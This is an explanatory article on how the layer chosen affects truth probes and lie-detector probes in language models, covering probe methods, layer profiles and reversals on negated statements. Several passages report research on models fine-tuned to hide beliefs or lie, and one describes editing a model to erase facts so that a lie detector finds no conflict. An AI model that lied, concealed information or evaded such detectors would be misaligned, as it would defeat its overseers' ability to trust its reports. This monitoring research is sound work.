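# How the choice of layer affects the results of truth probes and lie detectors in language models

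## What a truth probe measures and why a layer must be chosen

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text) and predicts whether a statement is true. A deception probe is similar but predicts whether the model is lying. Researchers build both because a model can write a falsehood even when its activations contain enough information to pick out the right answer.

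A language model consists of a stack of layers, dozens of them in large models, and each layer produces its own activations. Most probes use the activations from only one layer, so someone has to choose which. That choice can affect the probe's yes-or-no verdict on a statement.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*,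 layer l does this:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector that arrives at the layer, a(l) is the output of the attention part and m(l) is the output of the perceptron. The running total is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Most truth probes read the residual stream at the final token of a statement, because attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so an earlier token's vector cannot depend on the words that follow it.

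Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle between the vectors before and after each layer of a small model, Pythia-410m. The first and last layers turned the vector by close to 90 degrees. Most layers in between turned it much less, and by similar amounts. An idealised path that turns by 0.45 radians (about 26 degrees) at every middle layer described 99.6% of tokens reasonably well. In deeper models of the same family, the middle layers turned the vector by smaller angles, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

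Small changes in direction from one layer to the next do add up, however. In Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, *OrthoRank* (2025) found that similarity was high between adjacent layers and fell as the gap between layers widened, and *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reports the same pattern. A probe therefore gets much the same input from layers 15 and 16 of a 32-layer model, but may not from layers 5 and 25. Even adjacent layers can give somewhat different results. If a vector turns by 26 degrees, its cosine similarity to the original is still 0.9, but the part of the new vector at right angles to the original is more than 40% of its length. A linear probe measures only one direction, so the effect of the turn depends on whether the change falls along that direction.

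### How a linear probe works

A linear probe computes one number from the vector h:

score = w·h + b

The vector w has one weight for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. Training finds w and b from statements already known to be true or false.

The simplest method takes the difference between the two class means. Suppose a model's vectors have only three numbers, and at some layer two true statements give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), while two false ones give (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2). The mean of the true vectors is (3, 1, 1) and the mean of the false ones is (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives w = (2, −1, 0). Setting b = −2.5 puts a score of zero halfway between the means. The true statements then score 0.5 and 4.5, and the false ones score −3.5 and −1.5. A new statement with the vector (3, 2, 5) scores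 6 − 2 + 0 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the probe labels it true. The large third number has no effect because the two means do not differ there.

Logistic regression uses the same score but finds w and b differently. It passes the score through the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), treats the result as the probability that the statement is true, and adjusts w and b until those probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible. A score of 1.5, for example, becomes a probability of 0.82.

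The two methods can give different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a case where the statements also vary along a second feature whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to avoid interference from that feature, which helps it sort the training data but means that w no longer points along the truth direction. The difference in means does not tilt this way. On the larger models Marks and Tegmark tested, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. But when they pushed the model's activations along each direction, to make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false, the difference in means had the larger effect in seven of eight conditions.

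Researchers call the vector w a truth direction. The name is slightly too strong, because a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) point out this limitation of probing in general in *Cognitive Dissonance*.

### Ranking and thresholds

A probe's score becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold. Suppose a deception probe scores three lies at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and three honest answers at 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Every lie scores above every honest answer, but with a threshold of 0.5 the probe misses all three lies. Its accuracy (the share of verdicts that are correct) is then 50%, no better than chance. With a threshold of 0.25, the same probe's accuracy is 100%.

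AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank items, regardless of the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer or, for a truth probe, that a true statement scores higher than a false one. The example has nine such pairs, all in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If the weakest lie scored 0.18 instead of 0.30, one pair would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would be 8/9, or 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, more pairs are in the wrong order than in the right one, which is called an inversion, and at 0 every pair is in the wrong order. A fully reversed probe still separates the two groups perfectly, so it is useful to someone who knows it is reversed, but it will badly mislead anyone else.

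A probe's accuracy depends on its threshold as well as on how well it ranks statements. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested a probe on 245 sentences that a model had written. At layer 28 the AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.64, because the probe labelled too many sentences true. They then used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 0.71.

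Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a wider gap. They fine-tuned models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and tested several lie detectors on them. One was a deception probe based on a 2025 method by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. The probe's median AUROC was 0.75, but its median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 0.52. Applying the threshold therefore lost a fair amount of the information in the ranking. Cooney and colleagues also reran the 2025 work and found a discrepancy in how the released code computed the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers on a roleplaying test, down from 96%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, including the choice of layer,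 could change this figure a lot.

Many papers report AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the primary measure and leaves to future work the strict thresholds that a working lie detector would need. This is reasonable for comparing layers, but it means that a high AUROC at some layer does not determine how the probe will classify a particular statement.

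### Training, validation and test data

A probe can fit peculiarities of its training examples, so researchers divide their data into three sets. They use the training data to learn w and b, and the validation data (called development data in some papers) to make every other choice, including the threshold and the layer. They should use the test data only once, at the end, to measure the result.

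In their tests of prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors, including the choice of layer, on 3,000 samples and measured them on about 5,000 others. The two sets shared no questions and no prompts telling the model to lie. *LUMOS* (2026) likewise tries each layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on a development set. Without such a set, it is tempting to compare the test results for every layer and report the best score, which luck will have inflated somewhat.

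The split between training and test data also determines what a successful test shows. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%, but they also tested each probe on whole datasets about other subjects. Azaria and Mitchell always held out a complete topic, for example training on statements about animals and companies and testing on statements about cities. A probe that has only learned what true sentences about companies look like could pass a test on a random split but would fail on a held-out topic.

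### Truth probes and deception probes

A false statement is not always a lie. Marks and Tegmark define truth as the factual correctness of a statement, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and explicitly exclude deception. Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. By that definition, a model fine-tuned to claim the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise.

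*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a case that separates lying from making false statements. Someone prompts a model to promote a conspiracy theory. The model has learned many facts from the web that contradict the theory, so a lie detector could detect the conflict between those facts and the model's statements. If the person first edits the model to erase those facts, the detector has no conflict to detect, even though the statements are just as false.

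Truth probes and deception probes are therefore trained differently. A truth probe is trained on statements labelled true or false. Cooney and colleagues trained the deception probe described above on partial factual statements, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or to deceive, so that it learned to tell the two cases apart. To score a reply, they average the probe's scores over the reply's tokens. In their own design, they instead ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activations at the token where it answers yes or no.

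A lie detector that flags disagreements between a truth probe and the model's answer may pick up uncertainty rather than lies. *Cognitive Dissonance* found that in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure. Confident contradictions, which one would expect from a lie, were common on only one of three datasets.

### Where truth probes came from

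In late 2022 Burns and colleagues found directions that separate correct from incorrect answers, without using truth labels. In April 2023 Azaria and Mitchell used a supervised method, assembling 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics and training a classifier on the activations. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) applied linear probes to the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units inside each layer's attention part) before those outputs joined the residual stream. The probe on the best head, in layer 14 of LLaMA-7B, reached 83.3% accuracy on validation data from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Probes on many other heads did no better than chance. In October 2023 Marks and Tegmark probed the residual stream instead,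 using very simple statements, and argued that large enough models represent truth along a straight line.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason why a model would learn to represent truth linearly. In text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, so telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer toy transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only much later began to separate true from false linearly.

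### One probe for each layer

Probe weights that work at one layer may not work at another, so researchers train a separate probe at each. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) do this in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. This produces 32 candidate detectors, each with its own truth direction and AUROC. Plotting AUROC against layer gives a layer profile, which often peaks in the middle layers.

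Early papers gave mixed evidence on how much the choice of layer matters. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers in each of two 32-layer models. The 20th layer was best in one model and the 16th in the other, but the 28th was best on sentences the first model had generated, a result they could not explain. But *Cognitive Dissonance* found no substantial difference in accuracy between layers, and Marks and Tegmark saw the same overall structure in their plots at any layer from early-middle to late-middle.

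Comparing such results takes some care because papers number layers differently. In their work on depth scaling, Liu and colleagues call the initial token vector state 0 and count layers from 1, so the output of layer 15 is state 15. Csordás and colleagues count layers from 0 in their equation, so the output of layer 15 is state 16. Some papers count from the end. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) lists its candidate layers as 16, 20, 24, 28, −8 and −1. In a 32-layer model, −8 is the same as 24 if number 0 is the first layer's output, and the same as 25 if number 0 is the initial token vector.

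Being off by one layer probably does little harm in the middle of a model, where neighbouring layers are similar, but more at either end. When comparing models of different sizes, relative depth (a layer's position divided by the total number of layers) is more useful than the layer number. Csordás and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained linear maps from the layers of a shallower model to those of a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best.

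Readers of a single-layer result therefore need to know how accurate the probe is at that layer and whether, on the kind of statement at issue, it ranks true statements above false ones (or honest ones above lies) or the reverse. They also need to know whether the researchers chose the layer using a separate validation set or the same examples that produced the reported score.

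## How probe accuracy rises, peaks and declines with depth

In most published layer profiles, a truth probe's accuracy starts near chance in the first layers, rises quickly, peaks around the middle of the model and drops somewhat toward the end. The position of the peak depends on the model, the kind of statement and what the probe predicts. The decline is less consistent than the rise, and some profiles are almost flat after the first third of the model.

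### A typical profile

For *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 questions about financial compliance, medical protocols and transport, each with one right and one wrong single-token answer. One question asks whether a retired 68-year-old should buy high-yield bonds or treasury bonds. Marín ran each question through a model twice, once with each answer attached, and recorded the residual stream at the answer token after every layer. Marín then trained a logistic regression probe at each layer to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using five-fold cross-validation, which tests each fifth of the data on a probe trained on the other four fifths.

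| Model | Peak accuracy | Depth of peak | Accuracy at last layer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.85 | 35% | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 47% | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 45% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 52% | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.79 | 21% | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.74 | 41% | 0.62 | 0.12 |

All six models start at chance. Among the Llama models, the larger ones have higher peaks, although the 13B model also comes from an older generation, so size is not the only difference. The position of the peak shows no consistent trend with size (41%, 45% and 35% of depth, from smallest to largest). A seventh model, Qwen2 1.5B, stays at 0.50 in every layer. Marín thinks this is probably an artefact, because that model's tokenizer splits some answers into several tokens and the probe reads the wrong one.

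The rise in these numbers is clear, but the decline is less certain. Peak accuracy varied across the five test parts with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.09, which is about the size of the drops. The peak is also the highest of many noisy scores, so the last layer would look somewhat worse even if true accuracy were the same at every layer. The drop in all six models is weak evidence of a real decline, because the highest score cannot be lower than the last layer's score.

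Other studies, however, find the same shape. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on statements from fact-checking sites, film plots, legal bills and other sources. They told the model to support or refute each statement and probed the last token of the prompt. As probes, they used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, the difference in means and a small neural network. Accuracy was usually low in the early layers and highest in the middle ones.

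In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, training a probe on one kind of truth, such as empirical facts, and measuring its AUROC on others, such as logical or fictional truths. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, they tried every fifth layer and chose layer 33, at about 41% of depth. The average AUROC peaked at an intermediate layer in all the Llama and Qwen models they compared. Each chat model had the same best layer as the base model it was trained from, but AUROC fell more sharply in the later layers of the base models. Ying and colleagues plot this steeper drop but do not state its size or explain it.

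### The peak moves with the task

Probes tend to succeed only in later layers on statements that take a model more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues showed this with nine tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The simplest task uses statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Other tasks use statements that negate one of these, join two of them, give the number of cities in a list that belong to a country, or give the result of a sum with one to three operations.

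Probes trained and tested on the same task reached nearly perfect AUROC in the early to middle layers for single, negated and joined facts, and by layer 4 of 32 for the simplest facts. Arithmetic probes improved much later. Their AUROC on one-operation statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" was only about 0.65 at layer 12, but they separated true from false sums well by layer 25. Probes for counting over five or six cities also improved late, and never separated true from false statements as clearly. With five cities, their AUROC at layer 25 was 0.82.

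On one of the counting tasks, probe accuracy followed the same pattern across layers as it did for simple facts. The task uses statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille," which a model can check by recalling two facts, without keeping a count. This suggests that the amount of processing matters more than whether the sentence is worded as a counting problem. The evidence is limited because the harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues tested only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

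A researcher who chose layer 12 using statements about cities would have an excellent probe for those statements but a poor one for arithmetic. Early layers can also be misleading on simple facts, because some of their probes score almost perfectly on affirmative statements but rank false negated statements above true ones.

The evidence that logical structure moves the peak is weaker. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues asked models to label statements "True" or "False", with instructions to answer honestly, to answer incorrectly, or simply to answer. Their probes had to predict the answer that the instruction called for. On plain and negated statements, probe accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and near layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When they applied the same probes to 14 new datasets, mostly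 of statements joined by "and" or "or", the peak in Llama moved to layer 16. In Gemma, accuracy levelled off from layer 21 onward for one type of probe and fluctuated from layer to layer for logistic regression.

Long and colleagues suggest that Llama needs extra layers to work out the logic. They did not test this, and a shift of two layers is small. The new datasets also include less tidy claims on open topics, which could themselves have moved the peak. Llama itself labelled only 53% of the "or" statements correctly without an instruction to be honest or deceptive, so the probe's results on those statements are hard to interpret.

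The best layer also depends on how researchers build the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses eight probes on a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, at layers ranging from 18 to 34, or roughly 23% to 43% of depth. The advice to use a middle layer, even if sound, therefore leaves many layers to choose from. *HalluTracer* (2026) finds that the first half of the network works better in some models and the second half in others.

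Research on probes for other purposes gives further reason not to expect one best depth. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, probed 25 small language models on tasks such as classifying news and judging whether two sentences mean the same. The best layer was an early one in 61% of runs when the probe used the average over all tokens, and a late one in 67% when it used a special summary token. These percentages may not carry over to truth probes, because most of the models have a different architecture from the ones in truth-probing studies, but they show that the choice of token can also move the peak.

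### Profiles with little or no decline

The most detailed evidence for a flat profile comes from Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). They computed probe directions from about half of 5,882 true and false TruthfulQA answers and tested them on the rest, measuring AUROC at ten depths in three models. The table shows eight of those depths.

| Depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
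|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.821 |
| 25% | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.894 |
| 37.5% | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| 43.75% | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| 50% | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| 62.5% | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| 75% | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| 87.5% | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

In each model, probe accuracy rises to a peak in the middle layers and then declines by only about 0.02. This decline is probably real, since the 95% intervals extend only about 0.008 on either side of the peak values. The true intervals are somewhat wider, because answers to the same question are not independent. For most purposes, a researcher who used layer 28 of Llama instead of layer 14 would lose very little accuracy.

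Sadeghi and Becker found an even flatter profile for probes that predict whether the model can answer a trivia question correctly in at least one of six attempts. From three eighths of the depth to seven eighths, where the measurements stop, the AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its maximum in Llama and Qwen, and within 0.03 in Gemma. The measurements would therefore miss a sharp fall in the last few layers. The result also does not show that the layer matters as little for truth probes, which classify statements the model has read as true or false.

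A truth probe can stay accurate through a model's last layers on simple facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers on Llama-3-8B to separate true from false statements about which language a person speaks. Accuracy was above 95% in all the middle and last layers and peaked at layer 11.

It is unclear why Marín's drops are so much larger than 0.02. Marín measured accuracy instead of AUROC, included the last layer, and had only about 480 training examples in each round, compared with 2,944 for Sadeghi and Becker. Any of these differences could contribute, and so could the questions, many of which require the model to apply a rule to a client or patient.

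*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that accuracy can keep rising to the last layer when a probe predicts whether a model will refuse a question or answer it wrongly, rather than whether a statement is true. Kazei asked small models 784 factual questions, many about events after their training, and probed the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose with depth and reached 89.4% at layer 28, the last one, compared with 73.2% for always guessing "wrong answer". Accuracy also peaked at the last layer in Llama 3.2 3B, but in Gemma 2 2B it peaked at layer 19 of 26.

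Kazei also trained a probe to predict whether Qwen's answer would be correct. Its accuracy peaked at 82.4% at layer 18, but every layer from 10 to 28 was within one standard deviation of that. On a subset of 153 questions about obscure facts, layer 7 was the most accurate, but all 28 layers were within one standard deviation of it. When accuracies are this close, the best layer is almost no evidence of where the information is.

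### Why accuracy rises

The vector for the last token starts out with almost no information about the statement. In the data of Poulis and colleagues, every statement ends with a full stop, and the initial vector for a full stop is the same whether the statement is true or false. Before a probe can read the truth at the last token, the model has to retrieve a fact (such as which country Paris is in), compare it with the statement, and carry the result to that token through attention. This takes several layers, and a sum takes more because the model must first compute the answer.

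Ravfogel and colleagues worked out one way in which the comparison could happen. Their toy transformer reads a subject x, such as a city, and then an attribute y, such as a country. Write g(x) for the correct attribute of x. After training, the attention layer adds roughly this to the residual stream:

−α₁·e(x) + α₂·e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁·u(g(x)) − β₂·u(y)

Here e(x) is the input vector for subject x, g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which the stated attribute really belongs, u(y) is the output vector for attribute y, and the four coefficients are positive. The first two terms concern subjects, and the last two concern attributes. If the statement is true, y equals g(x), so the terms in each pair point in opposite directions and partly cancel. They don't cancel if the statement is false, because they then point in unrelated directions. The squared length of the sum is therefore 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ smaller for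 a true statement than for a false one.

A linear probe cannot directly detect a difference in length, but transformers contain a normalization step that rescales each vector to a standard length. Suppose all four coefficients are 1 and the vector has one more component that is 1 for every statement. For a false statement, the squared length is 4 + 1 = 5, so normalization shrinks the constant component to 1/√5, or about 0.45. For a true statement, the four terms cancel and the constant component stays at 1. A linear probe can then separate true from false statements using that component alone. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the trained toy model has a linear separator with normalization but not without it.

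The researchers call the toy model a proof of concept and do not claim that large models work this way. They found linear separation in small transformers of 2, 5 and 9 layers that they trained on natural-language facts. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct final word 4.55 times less likely. This fits their idea that models keep track of whether the surrounding text is true, but it does not show that Llama computes truth by cancellation and normalization.

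The results of Poulis and colleagues provide some indirect support for the general account, because statements that require more steps become readable in later layers. But their experiments did not interfere with any of those steps, so they do not show which layers retrieve the fact or compare it with the statement.

Marín tried a more direct test, activation patching, which copies a vector from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong answer, one layer at a time, and checks whether the model's output changes to match. No band of layers consistently restored the right answer in LLaMA-2 13B or Mistral 7B, and Marín concludes that the results do not point to a single location. But the two runs differ only in their last token, so copying that token's entire vector at any layer should restore the answer completely. StableLM did show full recovery at every layer, and Marín excluded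 it as an error. Since the excluded result looks like the expected one, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

### Why accuracy declines

The usual explanation for the decline is that late layers prepare the prediction of the next token. The token after a full stop depends on the topic and style of the text at least as much as on whether the last sentence was true. As late layers add information about that token, the truth signal may become a smaller part of the vector. Adarsh and colleagues cite earlier work for this explanation but do not test it.

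Kazei's experiments confirm that a last-layer probe may be detecting the model's next word. When Kazei converted the refusal probe's direction into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". For questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, Kazei then shifted Qwen's activation vector along the probe's direction by about 0.9 times the vector's length. The share of answers that opened with a refusal word rose from 10% to 97%. It makes sense that this probe works best at the last layer, because a property that determines the next word should be easiest to detect just before the model produces that word.

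By the same reasoning, a truth probe should also peak at the last layer when the next word is "True" or "False". Long and colleagues used this setup, but their probes peaked near the middle. They describe the information as persisting through the later layers, so accuracy may have declined only slightly. Still, the result counts against the idea that preparing the next token fully explains how accuracy changes with depth.

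Marín used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to the vector at an intermediate layer, to see which word the model would favour if it stopped there. In LLaMA-2 13B, the preference for the wrong answer in the wrong-answer run was strongest at 85% of depth, well after the probe's peak at 35%. In the other five models, this preference also peaked at 85% of depth or later. This order is consistent with the model first distinguishing right from wrong answers and later settling on its output, but it does not show that the second step weakens the first.

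Sadeghi and Becker also changed the truth signal at different depths. They shifted Llama's residual stream vector by 10% of its length, along the difference in means between true and false answers. At layer 10, this multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the best wrong answer by about 1.6. At layer 28, it barely changed the odds, although a probe there still had an AUROC of 0.937. A similar shift for sentiment at layer 28 roughly tripled the odds of positive words over negative ones, so late shifts can still affect the output. Llama may have mostly finished using the truth signal by layer 28, even though the signal remains in the vector.

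### Lost information and a probe that no longer reads it

A lower probe score can mean that the information about truth is gone, or that it is still there in a form the probe handles less well. Complete loss is less likely than one might expect because layers only add to the residual stream. Information disappears only if an update cancels it or later additions make it impossible to distinguish.

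A probe's accuracy can decline slightly even if the truth signal does not weaken. If the probe's scores for true and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC depends only on the distance between their centres divided by that width. Llama's AUROC of 0.960 at layer 14 corresponds to a distance of about 2.48 standard deviations, and its AUROC of 0.937 at layer 28 to about 2.16. If the centres stayed the same distance apart and the curves became 14% wider, the AUROC would fall from 0.960 to 0.937. Extra information about the next word could cause this widening.

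The truth direction may also become less uniform across domains in later layers. Marín's accuracy figures come from probes trained on finance, medicine and transport together. When Marín trained and tested probes within a single domain, the AUROC was nearly perfect from the early-middle layers onward in all six models. At the last layer, probes transferred between finance and medicine with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but to or from transport with only 0.52 to 0.74. This suggests that the late layers still separate right from wrong answers within each domain, but that a single direction for all three is harder to find. The comparison is inexact because the joint probes were measured by accuracy and the others by AUROC.

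In the experiments of Adarsh and colleagues, a small neural network probe did worse than the linear probes, even though it can represent everything they can and more. This was presumably because it had more weights to fit from the same limited data. A probe's score is therefore only a lower bound on the information present, and a low score cannot establish that the rest is gone, even when the probe is more flexible than a linear one.

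Changing a probe's training data can sometimes recover information about truth at the same layer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained on two contexts together mostly kept a perfect AUROC through the later layers, even at layers where a probe trained on only one context ranked examples from the other in reverse order.

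## Why early-layer probes reverse on negated statements

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can rank negated ones in reverse order, so that "Paris is not in France" gets a higher truth score than "Paris is not in Australia." Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found this problem when they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe on LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers. They trained the probe on affirmative sentences about several topics and tested it on a topic they had held out. They used both the original sentences and negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." This was its accuracy:

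| Layer | Science facts | Negated science facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.742 | 0.431 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.766 | 0.460 |
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.722 | 0.555 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe that couldn't distinguish true from false ones would have scored about 0.5. Five of the six scores were lower. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general.

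### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to two separate directions in the model's activations. Each statement has a truth value τ, which is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and a polarity p, which is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. A statement's position along the general truth direction depends on τ, while its position along the polarity-dependent truth direction depends on the product τp.

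| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

For these sentences, τp is +1 whenever the city is in the country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A model could therefore produce the polarity-dependent direction just by recalling which country each city is in. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that some layers represent such a feature, which they called "close association".

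A model's predictions about text can also reflect association rather than truth. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of affirmative city statements and the log probability the model gave them, but a correlation of −0.63 for negated city statements. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the statement false.

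### A simplified model of the reversal

A small model shows how these two directions can produce a reversal. It is only an illustration and leaves out most of what a real activation vector contains. Suppose that the vector at some layer is

h = aτg + bτpq

Here g is the general direction and q is the polarity-dependent one. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. The positive numbers a and b are the strengths of g and q at that layer.

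In affirmative sentences p is 1, so the true ones are at ag + bq and the false ones at −(ag + bq). A difference-in-means probe trained on them points along w = ag + bq. In negated sentences p is −1, so the vector is τ(ag − bq), and the probe's score is

w·h = (a² − b²)τ

If a is larger than b, true negated sentences get positive scores, as they should. If b is larger, true negated sentences get negative scores and false ones get positive scores, so the AUROC on negated sentences is 0. Affirmative sentences score (a² + b²)τ, which always has the right sign. The table gives the scores for three choices of a and b.

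| Statement | a = 1, b = 2 | a = 1.5, b = 1.5 | a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| False affirmative | −5 | −4.5 | −5 |
| True negated | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| False negated | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Real vectors also vary for reasons unrelated to truth. If this variation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction, the AUROC on negated sentences is 0.09 when a = 1 and b = 1.2, but 0.91 when a = 1.2 and b = 1. On affirmative sentences, it is almost exactly 1 in both cases. A modest change in the balance between the two directions, over perhaps a few layers, can therefore turn a probe that is badly reversed on negated sentences into one that classifies them well.

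### The reversal in Llama-3.1-8B

Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on 1,116 affirmative statements about simple city facts. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on other affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked well on both kinds of statement.

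Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance in the vectors lay along each direction. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of it and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the polarity-dependent direction's share had fallen, and the general direction explained more.

In the simplified model, these shares are proportional to b² and a². Under this model, the measurements imply that b is about twice a at layer 7 and equal to a at layer 12, so the reversal should end near layer 12, which is roughly where it does. But the model includes only these two directions, which together explain less than half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and about two thirds at layer 12.

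Experiments on how models process "not" suggest why they would represent associations between words before the effect of negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *How Language Models Process Negation*. Attention first carries information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then moves a representation of the whole phrase, "not an amphibian", to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Before that second step, the last token may hold information about which words belong together but little about how "not" changes their meaning. Zhou and colleagues did not study true and false statements, so applying their account to truth probes is an inference.

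A probe trained and tested only on sentences that contain "not" can succeed by detecting association and reversing the answer. The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on negated statements also became nearly perfect in the early to middle layers when tested on other negated statements, but this does not show that the model had combined "not" with the fact by then. To find out whether a layer represents the truth of the whole sentence, researchers have to test a single probe on both affirmative and negated statements.

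### Are the two directions a passing stage?

Bürger and colleagues also analysed layer 12, but in an earlier model, LLaMA3-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are about equally strong at that layer, but the same analysis would find mostly the polarity-dependent direction at layer 7 and mostly the general one at later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

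Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B when they plotted affirmative and negated city statements together at three layers. At layer 6, the two sets separated into true and false along opposite directions. The directions were roughly at right angles at layer 11 and aligned by layer 15. In the simplified model, the cosine of the angle between them is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), which is −1 when only association (b) is present, 0 when a and b are equal, and 1 when only general truth (a) is present. The three plots therefore fit a gradual shift from association to general truth.

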